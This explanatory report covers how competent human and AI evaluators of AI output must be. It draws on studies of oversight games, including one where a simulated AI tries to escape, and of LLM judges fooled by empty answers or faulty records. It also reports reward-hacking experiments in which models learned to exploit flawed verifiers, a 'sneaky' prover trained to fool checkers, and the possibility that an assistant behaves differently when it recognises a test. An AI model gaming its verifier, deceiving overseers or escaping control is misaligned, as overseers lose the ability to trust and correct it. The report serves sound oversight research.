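$$E(g)=\begin{cases}E_1 & \text{if } g\le g_1\\ E_1+\alpha(g-g_1) & \text{if } g_1<g<g_2\\ E_2 & \text{if } g\ge g_2\end{cases}$$

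Below *g*₁, the player is too weak for extra capability to improve its skill. Between *g*₁ and *g*₂, skill rises linearly with capability, with slope α. Above *g*₂, skill stays constant because there is nothing left to learn.

Engels and colleagues observed all three stages in a simple counting game, in which players take turns adding one to four to a total and the first to reach 21 wins. The weakest models didn't fit the curve very well. For the games that resemble oversight, the researchers describe straight-line trends and report no lower plateau, and their predictions assume that skill never levels off. They therefore observed the lower threshold only in the counting game, and whether one exists for oversight is untested.

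| Game | The overseer's task | What happened as models became more capable | Predicted success, 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | Judges improved, debaters didn't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden enemy in a group | Both improved, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault planted in a program | Both improved, opponents faster | 10.0% |
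| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Overseers improved, opponents didn't | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% win rate is barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses wins half of all debates. The win rates in the other games are far lower, but a player acting at random almost never wins those. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents produced more working faults, but each one was no harder to notice.

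The percentages in the last column are predictions for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one, and every check has to succeed. Suppose an overseer beats an equally capable opponent ten times in eleven, and both sides gain one point of skill for each point of capability. Against an opponent 400 points more capable, the overseer wins half the time. With one intermediate model halfway between them, each of the two checks succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. If the overseer has no advantage over an equally capable opponent, one direct check across the same gap succeeds 9% of the time and a chain of two succeeds 6%.

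A bigger problem with the predictions is that the models in the study, all from early 2025 or before, spanned only 274 points of general capability, which is less than the 400-point gap used in the predictions. The results are fairly good evidence that the balance between overseer and opponent differs from game to game, but the predicted success rates depend on the lines staying straight well beyond the data.

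### Do more capable judges defer less?

More capable judges might rely on their own reading and be harder to mislead. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) gave judges answers that cited technical standards for the internet, some of which had been replaced by newer ones. The judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of both the cited standard and the newer one, and sometimes a line from a record of which standards were still in force. When the record was correct, the judges caught nearly every outdated citation.

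The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed some outdated standards as current. The table shows how many of 24 such errors each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | With the faulty record | With a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

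Every judge did worse with the record than without it. Gemini, one of the two best at spotting the errors from the documents, declined the most. The judges usually approved the answer without mentioning that the documents and the record disagreed. When the researchers gave them a way to report such a conflict, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 errors, but the others rarely or never did. Gemini had apparently detected many of the conflicts and followed the record anyway.

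Shah, Kakade and Patel did not set out to compare models by size, and they decline to rank the four judges on so few items, but their results don't support the idea that stronger models defer less. The judges differed more in how they responded to the warning, which restored most of the lost catches for the three stronger judges but fewer than half for Gemma. Even this may not reflect better judgment, because where the catches came back, so did the false alarms the judges had raised when they saw only the documents. These judges seem to have switched from trusting the record to ignoring it, without weighing it against the documents.

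The evidence on deliberate tricks is also mixed. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe an attack in which the "answer" is only a punctuation mark or a stock phrase, such as the opening of a solution. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these empty answers and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8%, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. However, Gupta and Joshi report that larger judges are not reliably safer.

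Models can also be lenient with their own work. When the models in Song and colleagues' experiments scored their own answers out of ten, each model's most common score was ten. This could be favouritism, which a developer could reduce by having a different model do the judging. But the models might instead have lacked the competence to see what was wrong with their answers, and a different model might lack it too.

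Much newer models still produce work with plenty of faults for a judge to find. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its staff's own jobs, such as planning research projects. In October 2026, the leading models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. These tests don't measure how well the models would judge such work.

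### How accurate a verifier has to be for training

A verifier whose verdicts serve as rewards doesn't have to improve on accepting everything. It only has to push the model in the right direction. Gupta and Joshi explain that if its errors are random, the speed of learning depends on

$$J = \text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate}$$

where the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. In the notation used earlier for judges, *J* equals *s* − *f*, the rate at which the verifier rejects wrong answers minus the rate at which it rejects right ones. In theory, the model improves if *J* is above zero, learns nothing at zero and gets worse below it. The minimum is therefore a rejection ratio just above 1, however good the model in training already is. Even a verifier that catches 17% of wrong solutions would meet it if it rejected only 5% of right ones.

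Training can work despite a lot of random error in the rewards. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, giving a *J* of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so a positive *J* doesn't guarantee that training will work.

Real verifiers make systematic errors, and a model can learn to cause them. In another experiment, researchers altered a checker so that it also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". A model trained with this checker learned to use the word, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When a model was trained with an AI judge that wrongly accepted stock opening phrases, 94% of its outputs eventually consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

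A more capable verifier may delay this. One model learning to program reached a best score of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter AI verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. But average accuracy is a poor measure of the danger, because a verifier with a low initial error rate can still have one weakness that the model learns to exploit during training. Using several verifiers doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because they may not catch one another's mistakes. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading AI judges made such similar mistakes that together they were worth about two independent votes.

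## How can the minimum be lowered or tested for?

A developer whose evaluators are too weak can look for better ones or change the work so that it requires less competence. Changing the work usually removes the need for one part of an evaluator's competence, such as the habit of checking or the ability to follow every step of an argument, but the evaluator still needs the rest.

### Making people think before they see the advice

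Some evaluators could catch a wrong answer but don't try. Designers can push them to with "cognitive forcing", an interruption that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions on 199 people recruited online. In one, people made a decision before seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to wait for it, and in the third, they saw it only if they requested it.

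Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. The simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. The table covers only the choice of ingredient.

| What people had | Right overall | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
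| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestions with explanations | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| The same, with forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The last row combines the three versions, which did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

Forcing helped people catch many more of the AI's errors but hardly changed their overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it, so forcing also made them reject more good advice. Their rejection ratio rose from about 1.3 to 1.6, but matching an AI that is right 75% of the time takes a ratio of at least 3, so both groups would have done much better by copying the AI.

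Buçinca and colleagues also divided people by need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They conclude that forcing mainly helped people who scored high on it. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, only that group improved significantly when the AI was wrong, from 2% to 11%. But both groups got much better at choosing the ingredient to replace, rising from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. The groups differed more in skill, which matters because forcing can make people look for an error but can't help them recognise one. Even with forcing, people low in need for cognition made a mistake of their own 39% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 15% for the others.

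PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes a similar pattern. Faulty chatbot advice lowered people's accuracy from about 46% to 31%, but people who enjoyed thinking or were good at solving unfamiliar problems rejected it more often.

Another way to make people think is to show them only part of an explanation. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. Hiding part of an explanation seems to be a mistake if people can use the explanation to check the answer.

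Forcing also makes a system less pleasant to use. When the AI was wrong, Buçinca and colleagues' participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* suggests that professionals in healthcare or law may tolerate demanding systems, but that ordinary users tend to abandon them.

### Assistants that withhold advice

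An evaluator also has to know when to doubt the assistant. The assistant can take over part of this job if it can detect when it is likely to be wrong and withholds its advice in those cases.

Suppose an assistant would get 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, including only 10 of the 20 it is least sure about. If it withholds advice on those 20, it is right on 70 of the remaining 80. An evaluator who copies those 80 answers and gets 12 of the other 20 right alone scores 82, two more than by copying all 100. This evaluator only has to do better than chance on the 20 questions to add value. Second-guessing the other 80 answers becomes harder, because improving on them takes a rejection ratio above 7, compared with 4 for all 100.

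People may not react as designers hope to an assistant that sometimes withholds advice. Wolczynski and colleagues compared an AI that gave advice on all eight of a person's financial decisions with one that withheld it on two. The researchers told participants with the second AI that it gave advice when it judged its input to be beneficial, but had picked the two decisions without advice at random. Both AIs gave advice on the last two decisions.

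The 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest switched to the AI's recommendation on those last two decisions 38.2% of the time with constant advice and 53.3% of the time with the abstaining AI. The other 340 switched 73.4% of the time with constant advice and 68.1% with the abstaining AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts also found the abstaining AI less tiring. On questions they had first answered wrongly, they accepted advice from both AIs at similar rates early on (56.7% and 60.6%). Later they accepted it 41.4% of the time with constant advice and 67.2% with the abstaining AI, so abstention seems mostly to have kept them from losing patience.

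All the advice in this experiment was sound, so accepting more of it could do no harm. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether abstention protects novices from bad advice. It is also somewhat worrying that the self-rated experts became more receptive after the assistant's silences, because these were random and didn't indicate that the remaining advice was better. With a worse assistant, the same reaction would be over-reliance.

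Abstention also prevents only those errors that the assistant makes with low confidence. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, more than half of the AI's errors were on sentences where its confidence was above the cut-off. A deceptive assistant would have no reason to abstain.

### Training models to write answers that are easier to check

Some work is hard to check mainly because of how it is written. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model on primary-school mathematics and rewarded it only for right answers. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged these solutions more slowly and less accurately than ones the model wrote before this training.

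The researchers then tried a training game with two models. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A much larger model, the prover, is told to be either helpful or sneaky. It earns reward for right solutions that convince the verifier when it is helpful, and for wrong solutions that convince the verifier when it is sneaky. The verifier then trains on a mixture that includes these new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

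Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. By the end, the prover solved many more problems than it had before any training, and contractors judged its helpful solutions about as well as those from before training. But it solved fewer problems than the model rewarded only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracies as 60% for the prover and 80% for the model rewarded only for right answers.

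The contractors could presumably do primary-school mathematics and were short of time. The experiment therefore shows that clearer writing can make checking faster, but not that it lets people check work they couldn't otherwise follow. The sneaky solutions also became harder for contractors to catch, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

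Training in the game went well when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that checking may be impossible for a verifier that limited, which would mean that even a model trained to make itself clear can't help a judge below some minimum. But they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. Training also failed with a verifier as large as the prover, perhaps because the prover could easily predict its mistakes.

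Kim and Lee tried to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. The solver learns only to get answers right. The translator then rewrites each solution so that a verifier can check it, without changing the answer, and loses reward if it makes a wrong answer look convincing. On a similar set of problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained with a version of Kirchner and colleagues' method. Kim and Lee note that their version of that method gave the model no room to reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of its low score. The models were also small and old, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the translations.

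Both methods need an answer key during training. They also work against what seems to be a weak tendency among ordinary models for the more accurate ones to reason less legibly. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave two small models the opening parts of reasoning by 12 larger ones and recorded how often the small models then reached the right answer. More accurate models' reasoning tended to be less useful (correlation −0.39). The most accurate, gpt-oss-120B, ranked eleventh in usefulness, but Kimi K2 Thinking was third in accuracy and first in usefulness. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) also found that training only for right answers produced the least readable reasoning, but the loss was only 2.1 points in an AI rater's scores.

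### Panels of weak judges

A developer could combine several judges and take a majority vote. If the judges' errors are independent, this improves accuracy only when the judges are right more than half the time. With three judges, the majority is right 64.8% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only 35.2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

Combining judges into a panel may not help good judges much either. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, tested 16 small models as judges of answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions. They formed all ten three-judge panels from the best five. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%. That difference is about half the standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. If the three judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right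 almost 97% of the time.

The panel fell short because its members made many of the same mistakes. Suppose *K* judges each err with probability ε, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ̄. The share of judges who are wrong on a question then has the variance

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{K}\,\big[1+(K-1)\bar\rho\big]$$

With no correlation, the bracket equals 1 and the variance shrinks as the panel grows. With perfect correlation, the bracket equals *K*, which cancels the *K* underneath, and the panel is no steadier than one judge. In between, the panel has the variance of a smaller number of independent judges:

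$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\bar\rho}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models from seven families. By this formula, the nine are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and adding more similar models would never raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. A developer therefore shouldn't treat a unanimous verdict as nearly certain.

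Kohli's panel already used models from different companies, so doing that is not enough to solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise found that ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

Some of this correlation may come from errors in the answer keys, because when a key is wrong, all the judges who answer correctly will appear to share a mistake. Laddha and colleagues' judges saw a reference answer, and a program that occasionally misreads formatting decided whether each verdict was right. Kohli's key was the majority opinion of 100 people on questions where people often disagree.

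Finding out which judge is best takes an answer key, so a panel can still be useful to someone who doesn't have one, but it doesn't reliably do as well as its best member. Kohli's panel matched its best member on one set of questions and did 6.5 and 2.5 points worse on two others. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, groups of judges who debated their verdicts always did worse than their strongest member alone.

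### Letting software check every step

A formal proof checker replaces much more of the evaluator's competence. Mathematicians write a statement and its proof in a programming language such as Lean, and software checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It checks the last step as strictly as the first, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

On 20 November 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that Alpöge found the proof while working with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the only paper Alpöge published was a four-page note. Reading the Lean proof at a line a second without stopping would take more than six months.

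The people who maintain Lean's tools and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they had confirmed four things:

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully checked the statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
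3. Two independent tools had compared the theorem that the code proves with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
4. Several independent checkers had accepted the proof. They worked on an exported copy, so that malicious code in the original files could not affect the result.

Software did nearly all of the last three. The first needed people, who had to decide whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's statement is roughly

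$$\text{for every complex } s:\quad \zeta(s)=0,\; s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\; s\neq 1 \;\Longrightarrow\; \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

The statement is only one line, but a reader has to know a lot to approve it. They have to know that the zeta function, ζ, is zero at the negative even numbers, and that the hypothesis doesn't concern those zeros. They also have to know why the statement leaves out *s* = 1. ζ has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one by convention. And they have to look up how Mathlib defines ζ, since the checker would also accept a proof about some other function with the same name.

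Small changes to a statement can make the proof worthless. Adding a condition that *s* must be below some fixed height would make the theorem much weaker. Adding two contradictory conditions would make it apply to nothing, and the checker would accept it with any conclusion. Changing the order of "every" and "some" is just as serious, since "every lock has a key that opens it" is a much weaker claim than "some key opens every lock".

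According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), the most expensive failure in this kind of work is proving a valid theorem that isn't the intended one. Before large-scale proving begins, *LeanMarathon*'s reviewer compares the hypotheses, quantifiers (words such as "every" and "some"), definitions and conclusion with the original. The audit in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) also searches for the Lean command "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof.

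Experts make these mistakes too. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) gives an example from Flyspeck, the very careful formal proof of Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. A variable in the formal statement had a different scope from the one the informal claim required. The paper also notes that many people have examined the definitions in a shared library, but perhaps nobody has examined those an author adds for one proof, so an auditor must read each of these as well as the theorem. Sometimes the mistake is in the original problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) has a category for test problems that were ambiguous or false before anyone translated them into Lean.

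An AI could compare the statements, but then the evaluator would have to trust another assistant. *M2F* (2026) uses AI reviewers only to sort cases and leaves the final decision to a human expert, because the reviewers may miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the formal statements.

Proof checkers greatly lower the minimum competence an evaluator needs for a claim like the Riemann hypothesis, because experts already agree on its formal statement. For a new claim, someone must first work out a formal statement that captures what is meant. The same applies to software. If a programmer specifies only that a sorting program's output must be in ascending order, a checker would approve a program that always returns an empty list. Noticing this gap requires a clear idea of what the program is for, but no skill at writing proofs.

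### How to test an evaluator

An organisation can test whether an evaluator is good enough by planting errors in advice on questions with known answers. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment is a good model. They controlled which suggestions were wrong, measured separately how often people accepted wrong advice, and compared the results with those of people working alone and of the AI alone.

A test usually needs a higher share of errors than ordinary work, which makes its overall score misleading. Suppose the assistant is wrong in 100 of 200 test cases, and an evaluator rejects 60 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones. The evaluator is right 75% of the time, well above the deference baseline of 50%. But if the assistant is right 95% of the time at work, the same rates of rejection give

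$$0.95\times 0.90+0.05\times 0.60=0.885$$

or 88.5%, which is 6.5 points worse than accepting everything. The two rejection rates are therefore the results to keep, since the organisation can apply them to the assistant's real error rate and to the cost of each kind of mistake.

Measuring these rates takes many cases. If an evaluator rejects 10 of 100 right answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5.5% to 17.5%. Even if the rate for wrong answers were known to be exactly 60%, the rejection ratio could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 11. Testing an evaluator who must almost never miss an error takes even more cases. Someone who catches all of 30 planted errors might still miss one in ten, and showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 errors without a miss.

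The errors should also resemble those the evaluator will meet. Random mistakes are often easy to see, so a test should include the assistant's own past mistakes. If the concern is a dishonest assistant, the test should include answers written to deceive, which a model trained like Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover could supply. The evaluator should also be making the real decision. Buçinca and colleagues warn that artificial tasks, such as predicting what an AI will answer, make people pay more attention to the AI than they would at work. Mixing unannounced errors into ordinary work avoids some of this problem, provided somebody removes them before they do damage.

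Elasky and colleagues' audit for AI judges also compares the critic with the judge working alone. For people too, a round of similar questions answered without help shows whether the advice is doing harm.

A pass applies only to the assistant used in the test. A better assistant raises the rejection ratio an evaluator needs, and Zhou and colleagues found that its errors are often harder to spot. The organisation should repeat the test whenever it changes the assistant. Even then, the test covers only questions that somebody can mark, and a capable assistant might behave differently if it recognises the test.

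### What EU law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires competent oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

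For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. This keeps one reviewer from copying the other, but both may still simply accept the system's match.

Both articles' duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

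The Act doesn't define "necessary competence" or specify how to measure it. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires organisations to decide what competence their staff need and to keep evidence that they have it. The standard accepts education, training or experience as the basis for competence and prescribes no test. An employer could follow both the Act and the standard without measuring how often its overseers accept wrong advice. Article 14 calls for overseers to be aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough to prevent it. Similarly, participants in Kovach and colleagues' study misused an AI's advice even when they knew its accuracy.
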